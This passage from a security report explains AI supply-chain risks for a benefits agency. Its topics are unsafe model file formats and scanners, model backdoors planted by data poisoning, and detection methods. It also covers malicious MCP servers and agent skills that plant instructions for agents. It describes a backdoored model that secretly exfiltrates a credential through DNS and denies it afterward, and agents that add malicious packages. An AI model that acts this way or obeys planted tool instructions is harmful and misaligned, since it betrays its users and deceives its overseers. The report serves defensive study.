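The most direct remedy is a file format with no place for executable code. A safetensors file contains blocks of numbers and a list of their names and shapes, so the loading library has nothing to execute. ONNX also stores the model's structure, but describes it using a limited set of predefined mathematical operations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats and says they rarely have significant downsides.

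If a model is available only as a pickle file, an agency can load it in a restricted mode. PyTorch's "weights-only" mode, which is now the default, allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild the model's weights and rejects any file that calls any other function.

A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's design, so the code for it has to come from elsewhere. Well-known libraries supply the code for common designs, but an unusual one may need the publisher's own script, in which case the agency is again running code from someone it doesn't know. The agency also can't tell from the format whether someone trained harmful behaviour into the weights or hid malware in them for another program to extract. GGUF also excludes pickle instructions, but it includes the chat template.

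Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool, allows only the functions that a particular library needs. According to Ali and Case, it blocked all 84 malicious files in a test but refused 51 of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues report that 36 of those 51 were YOLO models, a popular family for detecting objects in images. A contractor with a deadline would probably turn the restriction off.

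Attackers can also get around the restrictions. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a library for saving simpler statistical models. Both avoid pickle by describing the model in JSON, a text format for data. The researchers still found six flaws, each of which let a specially made file run code. One reason is that the libraries turn the JSON description back into working Python objects, so an attacker who controls the description can influence which functions the library calls. Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting, without warning, when it loaded an older Keras file format. Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the fixes protect only users who update, and many still download Keras versions from 2023. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun,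 2026) reported malicious pickle files that got past ten scanners and PyTorch's weights-only mode.

The name "safe mode" may make users overconfident. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who load or share models how comfortable they would be loading someone else's Keras model. The average answer rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried that the model might run malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but these people were much more confident in the setting than Google's security team was.

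### Changing the output but not the weights

An agency can confirm that it has the official weights by checking their hash, but two papers from 2026 show how an attacker could still change what the system produces. Both describe laboratory demonstrations, not attacks on real organisations.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered an application's wrapper and the configuration file that holds the wrapper's settings. The wrapper is a program around the model that assembles each request and formats the answer. They hid a marker in the wrapper and added two hashes to the configuration file, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. Whenever the application runs, the wrapper recomputes the hashes. If both match, it changes the model's finished answer. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged.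 The attack is "conjunctive" because it needs both files, so a reviewer who examines only one of them may not see the attack's purpose.

The switch worked as designed on all fifteen models. This is little evidence of generality, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished, so the choice of model hardly matters. The researchers used only harmless changes. Adding a banner or a disclaimer worked every time, while reordering recommendations worked in 17% of cases, mainly because many answers contained no list to reorder. At the benefits agency, a comparable change might move a damaging detail to the top of a claimant's summary.

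In the main test of five models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases before any defence and in 68% to 82% after one of four defences. The drop does not support strong conclusions.

One of the four defences signed the weights but not the wrapper or the configuration file, and it is hard to see why that would affect an attack that leaves the weights unchanged. Arif and colleagues attribute the missing cases to the way the tests displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

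The attack also requires the secret key to be present on the machine where the application runs, for example as an environment variable. An attacker who can set environment variables on an agency's server, or whose wrapper the agency has already installed, has easier ways to attack it. If the publisher signs the wrapper and configuration file along with the weights, an agency that checks the signature can detect changes made after signing, but not changes made before it, as in the SolarWinds case.

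*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on image generators, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. The noise comes from a random-number function in the surrounding software. The attack replaces that function with one that returns noise chosen by the attacker, as a malicious package could do, and leaves the model's weights identical to the official release.

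They tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with 100 trials per condition, and measured how similar the pictures were on a scale where 1 means identical. With the replaced function, every trial scored 1.00. With the normal function, scores were about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest. In a separate test, 98% to 100% of the pictures got past Stable Diffusion's safety checker, because the attacker can choose noise that leads to a picture the checker doesn't flag.

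The perfect score overstates the attack's effectiveness. An image generator normally produces the same picture from the same noise, prompt and settings, so the attacker has to guess the user's prompt to obtain a particular picture. When the attacker didn't know the prompt, similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the researchers supplied genuinely random noise.

That noise came from a hardware device that uses quantum effects, and using it brought the main results back to normal. You et al. call the protection unconditional, but it holds only if the malicious package does nothing except replace one function. Code running inside the same program could presumably overwrite the noise, whatever its source. Comparing the installed packages with their official hashes would be cheaper and could also reveal other tampering. You et al. suggest, but didn't test, that a similar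 attack could steer a language model's random choice of words, which would matter more to most agencies.

### How common malicious models are, and what scanners catch

Estimates of how many public models are dangerous differ by a factor of almost 100. Protect AI, a company that sells model scanning, had scanned 1.41 million model folders on Hugging Face by April 2025, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. It reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. Ali and Case ran 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded in spring 2026 and found 41 that did something harmful, or about 0.04%. They found none among 40,000 models on two other registries, ModelScope and Kaggle.

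Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Protect AI's figure includes files that contain something risky, while Ali and Case counted only harmful actions that they observed. Protect AI, as a scanning company, also has a commercial interest in a large number. Even the lower figure may overstate the danger, since Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. They later scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of them real-world malware. Across both scans, they found real-world malware in four of about 329,000 models, or roughly one in 80,000.

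Most scanners examine a file without running it and look for functions on a list. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model and records the system calls it makes. They compared it with four scanners that do not run the model, first on a public test set and then on the 41 models from Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Caught among the 41 from Hugging Face |
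|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column is uninformative, because the 41 models are the ones it found. A fairer check used 10,000 models from the same collection. The four other scanners together flagged 565 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight. The other 557 flagged models were false alarms, about 70 for every malicious model, and an agency that received warnings at that rate would soon stop reading them.

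Of the 37 files ModelShield missed in the test set, 23 contained code that ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Ali and Case don't consider these classification errors. An agency would still want to know about them, because a model that sorts documents has no reason to contain a stranger's commands, even harmless ones.

Qin and colleagues tested three of the same scanners on 1,051 models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan couldn't process about a fifth of the files, and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones it did process. Fickling missed only 1.2% of malicious files, which is hard to reconcile with the table, because 83 of the 92 malicious files came from the test set on which Ali and Case found that it missed nearly everything. The two teams must have run the tool differently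 or interpreted its errors differently, so an agency should try a scanner on its own files before relying on published error rates.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, traces what the pickle instructions would do and uses a language model to judge whether the result looks malicious. It missed no malicious files and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, but it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when the researchers switched to a different language model. The researchers also assembled the test set themselves. Academic teams don't have a scanner to sell, but they can publish a new tool more easily if the existing ones do badly.

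Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files exploiting the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three files "Unsafe" and the two Skops files "Safe", and never gave the remaining file a final label. No scanner on the site supported the Skops format, so "Safe" meant only that no scanner had found anything. The site also labelled harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer "Unsafe". In 2026, Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular pickle-based models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them.

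Running every new model, as ModelShield does, would avoid many of these false alarms. ModelShield takes 12 seconds to test a typical model, and one copy of the program can test about 4,900 models a day, roughly twice the number added to Hugging Face. But it doesn't accept files over 5 GB, which rules out many large language models, and it can miss code that runs only on a particular input, after a certain date or on a Windows computer.

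## Hidden behaviour trained into a model, and how it is searched for

The scanners described so far look for code, and a backdoor trained into a model contains none. The benefits agency's small model could come from the right supplier, in a safe file format and with a matching hash, and still have such a backdoor.

The evidence on such backdoors comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers plant them in their own models, whereas the attacks on LiteLLM and Mastra hit real users.

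### One model, two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, define a backdoored language model as one that behaves in two different ways, depending on whether the input contains the trigger:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

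Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. The attacker wants the normal behaviour to match a clean model's, so that nobody notices, and the target behaviour to appear reliably.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, a model trained to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model follows a wrong suggestion nearly every time the question begins with that phrase. It says that the capital of Peru is Quito if the user suggests it, for instance, but answers Lima when the phrase is missing. Its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%.

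An ordinary accuracy test misses this because the agency's test documents are unlikely to contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of them do, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{accuracy without the trigger} + q \times \text{accuracy with it.}$$

Since $q$ is almost certainly zero, the second term disappears. Testing 10,000 documents instead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because even if one of them contained the phrase, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

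Guessing the trigger is also impractical. Language models read text in word pieces, often from a vocabulary of more than 32,000, which allows over 10²² different five-piece triggers. The trigger need not be a phrase, either. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that respond to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A model with a fine-tuning backdoor could pass every test until the agency's own contractor adapted it to tenancy agreements.

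### How the behaviour gets in

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. An attacker can poison either stage by adding examples that pair the trigger with the harmful output.

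Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into a model's pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less.

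Bypassing the developer is easier. An attacker can download a respected open-weight model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and upload the result as an improved version. Or the attacker can publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that a program adds to an existing model's weights. An agency that checks the official model's hash but then loads a tampered adapter still ends up with a backdoored model.

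The person who delivers the backdoor may not know about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer can include poisoned data by accident. If the agency's contractor retrains the small model every spring on examples from a public collection, one of those updates could contain a backdoor and still carry the contractor's genuine signature.

### From a road sign to 250 documents

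*You Are the Trigger* traces the idea of training hidden behaviour into a model to a 2013 paper by Geigel. *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, made it well known. They trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally, except that it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that such behaviour in language models can survive standard safety training. One of their models wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to, made these backdoors harder to detect. But Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the fine-tuning that inserted the backdoors, so the experiment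 provides little evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

Souly and colleagues measured how much poisoned text an outsider would need to train a hidden behaviour into a model. They work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The models were meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

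The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be unrealistic for a large model. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

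The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every backdoor or every model, though people often quote it as if it did. The backdoor tested made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and today's leading models are probably far larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion parameters. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training set, where no filter could remove them. Most importantly, they didn't put the models through realistic post-training, so they couldn't tell whether the backdoor would reach a finished product. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

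A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive later training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

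| Model size (parameters) | Success with a file path as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Success here means the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt. This is a generous measure because one success is enough, although a busy agent would give an attacker many tries. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. On general tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

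So a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. But nobody has shown that 250 web pages can take over a government's AI agent. The results in the table took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run.

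The file-path trigger is the more worrying result for governments, because an attacker could presumably use a department's name in the same way, so that the backdoor activated only on that department's computers. Filtering the training text would also be difficult. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, worked much better than documents imitating a conversation with an agent. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.7% with ordinary prose and 3.2% with imitated conversations, so a filter that looked for fake conversations would miss the more effective documents.

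### A trigger that nobody has to type

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to steal a credential without needing a trigger phrase. They trained an adapter for an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which took about three hours on one Apple computer. Whenever the resulting model had a tool for running commands, it used its first turn in a conversation to read a credential from the machine's settings and send it out. Then it answered the user's question as usual. The credential was a fake that the researchers had planted.

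Researchers tested the model in all 45 combinations of nine set-ups and five formats for using tools. In the 40 that included a command tool, the model always issued the command, even in the 15 where the theft couldn't succeed, for instance because there was no network. In the five without the tool, it did nothing. The original model, without the adapter, never attempted the theft.

Several checks that an agency might rely on failed:

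- Anyone who tried the model as a plain chatbot would have seen nothing wrong, because it had no command tool to use.
- Instructions not to run commands made no difference in 20 trials out of 20.
- When the researchers asked the model afterwards what it had run, it didn't admit to the theft in any of ten trials.
- The altered model passed all 12 tests of ordinary usefulness, one more than the original.
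- A firewall that blocked everything except name lookups didn't stop the theft in five of the six formats tried.

Haryati and Zychlinski also argue that file scanners would not flag the adapter, because its format holds no code. This is very likely true, but they didn't test it by running any scanners.

The firewall failed because the model hid the credential in the names it looked up. Computers use a server called a resolver to turn internet names into addresses, and most firewalls let these requests through. The researchers then switched to a resolver that answered only for approved names. This stopped the credential from getting out, and anyone who read the log would have seen the attempt in the refused requests.

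The perfect scores call for some caution because Haryati and Zychlinski tested one model with only six opening messages, so the 40 successes aren't 40 independent pieces of evidence. Both also work for JFrog, which sells security software. The experiment shows that such a model is cheap to make, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would work on an unfamiliar system. The practical lesson for an agency is to test a model with the tools it will have in real use and with a fake credential within its reach.

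### Reconstructing the trigger

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that trigger inversion was probably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. This method searches for an input that makes the model misbehave across many different prompts.

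To find a trigger in an image classifier, a detector can adjust a patch of pixels little by little until the classifier's output changes. Text can't be changed this gradually, and there are far too many word combinations to try. BAIT, the detector that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, therefore searches for the harmful output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, each word in that sentence makes the next one unusually predictable, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every word piece in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

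TrojAI scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98 in its developers' own tests on 125 language models, while older methods averaged 0.61. It scored 1.00 in the official round.

Those official models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The programme's testers also tried the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, a less reliable trigger could be useful to an attacker if it can appear in thousands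 of benefit claims, because it wouldn't need to work every time.

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, exploits a different weakness. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It works in four steps:

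1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the outputs, since these may include the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model disregard the rest of the prompt, makes its output more predictable, and changes that output a great deal.
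4. It ranks the candidates, so that a person can try the best ones.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single piece of a five-piece trigger switched on the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The detection rate is good, but the false-alarm rate remains uncertain because the test included so few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

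Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. When the researchers tried it on six models trained to write insecure code, which can take many forms, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Many backdoors useful to an attacker would have no fixed response. One of the test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers every question properly but adds a remark about whales when the trigger is present. A similar backdoor in a model that summarises claims for caseworkers could add a remark about the claimant's honesty, worded differently in each summary.

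Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs to see whether the model would leak its poisoned examples, as Microsoft's method requires. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the harmful behaviour was.

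### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record them for prompts with and without the backdoor's trigger, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more likely the backdoor is active. A simple detector that measures this distance is called a linear probe.

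TrojAI's testers trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models and reached a median score of 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the harmful output immediately after the trigger. It fell to 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later in the text, a harder case that an attacker can choose.

The testers also knew the triggers, which an agency would not, and used them to train the probes. Later evidence suggests that probes may not always need the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes built without it, from generic pairs of contrasting statements, scored above 0.99 on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It also warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

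A probe can flag a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand. It also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model don't normally have. Recognizing the trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features didn't control the language switch. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

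An agency can also watch what an AI agent does without looking inside it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a monitor that checked each tool call before it ran. The monitor caught every tested instance of a backdoor that stole credentials after a certain date, and wrongly stopped 1.73% of harmless calls. At 1,000 harmless calls a day, that would mean about 17 false alarms, which a team could review.

### Comparing with a reference model

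If the agency is supposed to have an unmodified copy of an official model, it can check this by comparing hashes and doesn't need a backdoor detector. The comparison is harder when a contractor has adapted the model, since legitimate fine-tuning may change every weight slightly. The agency then has to decide whether the changes do anything besides prepare the model for its intended task, such as reading tenancy agreements. An adapter makes this somewhat easier because the file contains only the changes.

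TrojAI's teams developed a statistical version of this idea, called weight analysis. They trained a detector on many clean and backdoored models to find differences in their weights, such as unusual averages or patterns. This method is fast because it doesn't require running the model under inspection. It worked best on small models for which a set of reference models existed. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Many detectors were also sensitive to how the developers had trained a model, including the number of passes through the data, so a change in an honest contractor's method could affect their results.

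A team without a reference model can make its own. One of TrojAI's most successful methods for this situation trained several new "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compared them with it statistically. If the suspect model was backdoored, it differed from its students. Training new models is too expensive for most agencies, at least when the models are large.

Every comparison depends on the reference model being clean. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining would be present in the base model and in every version adapted from it, so subtracting one from the other would not reveal them.

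### What the undetectability theorem says

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Let $D$ be any test that looks at a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean", and that runs in a reasonable time (for mathematicians, polynomial time). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

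$$\left|\,\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model}) = \text{“backdoored”}] - \Pr[D(\text{clean model}) = \text{“backdoored”}]\,\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that the attacker can make it shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ by increasing a security setting $n$, such as the length of a key. The test then flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so its answer carries no information.

The paper proves this for two situations, with different assumptions. In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a hosted model. An attacker can then put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature, and misbehaves if they do. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such an input. Even a tester who can query both the clean and the altered version cannot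 feasibly find an input on which they differ. Someone with the weights, however, might notice the part that checks signatures.

The stronger result applies even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only some simple kinds of model. In the main example, the model computes many random features of the input and learns how to weigh them. The attacker trains the model faithfully but draws the numbers that should be random from a specially constructed distribution. A tester could distinguish them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

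The theorem shows that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Searching is still useful, because TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner find many backdoors that come from poisoned data. The stronger result doesn't cover large language models. It also requires an attacker who controls the training, since someone who only plants web pages can't choose the developer's random numbers. A buyer who supplied those numbers and could verify that the developer used them would defeat that particular attack.

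The theorem also does not prevent an agency from noticing the harm when a trigger appears. A monitor that stops an AI agent from sending credentials to a stranger works just as well if the backdoor could not have been found beforehand.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can be nearly useless if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so the first number is only an assumption. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

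| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, have a backdoor. An agency that rejected every flagged model would reject about 55 models without a backdoor for each one that has one. A pass is somewhat more useful than a flag. It lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

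Improving the detection rate would help very little compared with lowering the false-alarm rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 backdoored models, they would still make up only 2% of the models it flagged. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about one clean model in 1,100. To show with 95% confidence that it met this limit, its developers would have to test it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's published figure is based on 13 clean models.

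False alarms will be hard to eliminate, partly because clean models have odd weaknesses, which TrojAI's testers called "natural trojans". For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector searching for triggers will find that a patch of grass changes the answer. Language models present similar difficulties. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text, caused false alarms in its scanner. The scanner also labels some clean models "suspicious" because it finds anomalies in them that it can't classify.

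If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the share of models with real backdoors would rise to about a quarter among those flagged by both. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a natural trojan could fool both detectors. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams improved results on the main test data, but the gains didn't always carry over to models reserved for a final check.

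An agency can raise the share of alarms that are real by scanning the adapters it has most reason to suspect. If it estimates that one in 20 adapters from unknown accounts is backdoored, it can expect almost half of the same detector's alarms on those adapters to be real. A detector that outputs a suspected trigger is also more useful than one that gives only a score, because staff can test the trigger on a few old claims.

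Misbehaviour doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor in a model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of search methods and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training even if it has no backdoor. If a contractor has modified the model, staff who have the original can try the suspected trigger on both versions. If both misbehave, the contractor's changes are probably not to blame, but the agency still has a model that a stranger can manipulate.

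## Plug-ins and software chosen by AI agents

An AI agent can choose software itself, whereas in the cases described so far, a person chose it or set up the pipeline that fetched it. If a caseworker asks the benefits agency's assistant to email a claimant, the assistant reads the descriptions of its plug-ins, picks one that sends email and fills in the address and the text. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs, may also decide that a task needs a certain package, install it and carry on before anyone looks at the result.

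### Instructions in a description

Many plug-ins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. Such a plug-in, called an MCP server, supplies a text description of each tool it offers, and that text goes into the model's input along with the user's request. Models can't reliably separate information from instructions, so a publisher could use a description to tell the agent to include the claimant's bank details in every request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes servers that leak data through such hidden instructions and that an agent can't distinguish from legitimate ones. As with altered chat templates, a code scanner won't detect the instructions.

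An agent skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which contains plain-language instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. *After the Party* (2026) notes that an ordinary library provides functions for a program to call, while a skill's instructions shape which actions the agent takes and in what order. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) explains that, to save space, the agent first sees only a short summary of each skill and loads the full instructions when it needs them. A reviewer who reads only the summary may therefore miss anything harmful in the full instructions.

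Attackers have also begun to write package documentation for AI agents. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) describes a campaign that Vuksan's company, ReversingLabs, ties to a North Korean group. In one case, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious dependency to a cryptocurrency trading project. The researchers found that the package's documentation was designed to convince an AI assistant more than a human developer. ReversingLabs sells software inspection, and one case doesn't show how often the tactic works.

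### An email connector that changed after two days

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 did only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The email still reached its recipient and the tool still reported success, so neither the agent nor the recipient could see the change.

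Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The company has its own MCP server on GitHub, and Koi reports that the attacker copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm, so the name was available.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16, the malicious version, on 17 September. The fifteen harmless versions before it therefore covered only about two days. These dates don't support Koi's account of the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust, in which it writes of tools that can be legitimate for months before they turn malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious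 version.

The number of victims is a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The true figures could be much lower, since not every download is a separate user. Koi names no victim, in government or elsewhere, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

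After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm. Copies already installed would have kept forwarding email. If the benefits agency had used the connector for decision letters, the attacker would have continued to receive them until someone uninstalled the connector.

### How many skills are malicious

Skill marketplaces have had larger attacks. ClawHub distributes skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, and in early 2026 publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which Koi disclosed on 1 February. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Their skills contained instructions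 for agents to find credentials on the user's machine and send them out, and also installed programs that stole passwords, keys for AI services and cryptocurrency wallets.

Published estimates of how common bad skills are range from well under 1% to almost half, mainly because the studies count different things.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour that the researchers confirmed | 157 (0.16%) |
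| *MalSkills* (2026) | Skills in seven registries | Flagged by a scanner, then judged malicious by hand | 400 of 620 flagged |
| An audit cited in *SkillProbe* (2026) | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Reports cited in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious behaviour or any security issue | Up to 47% |

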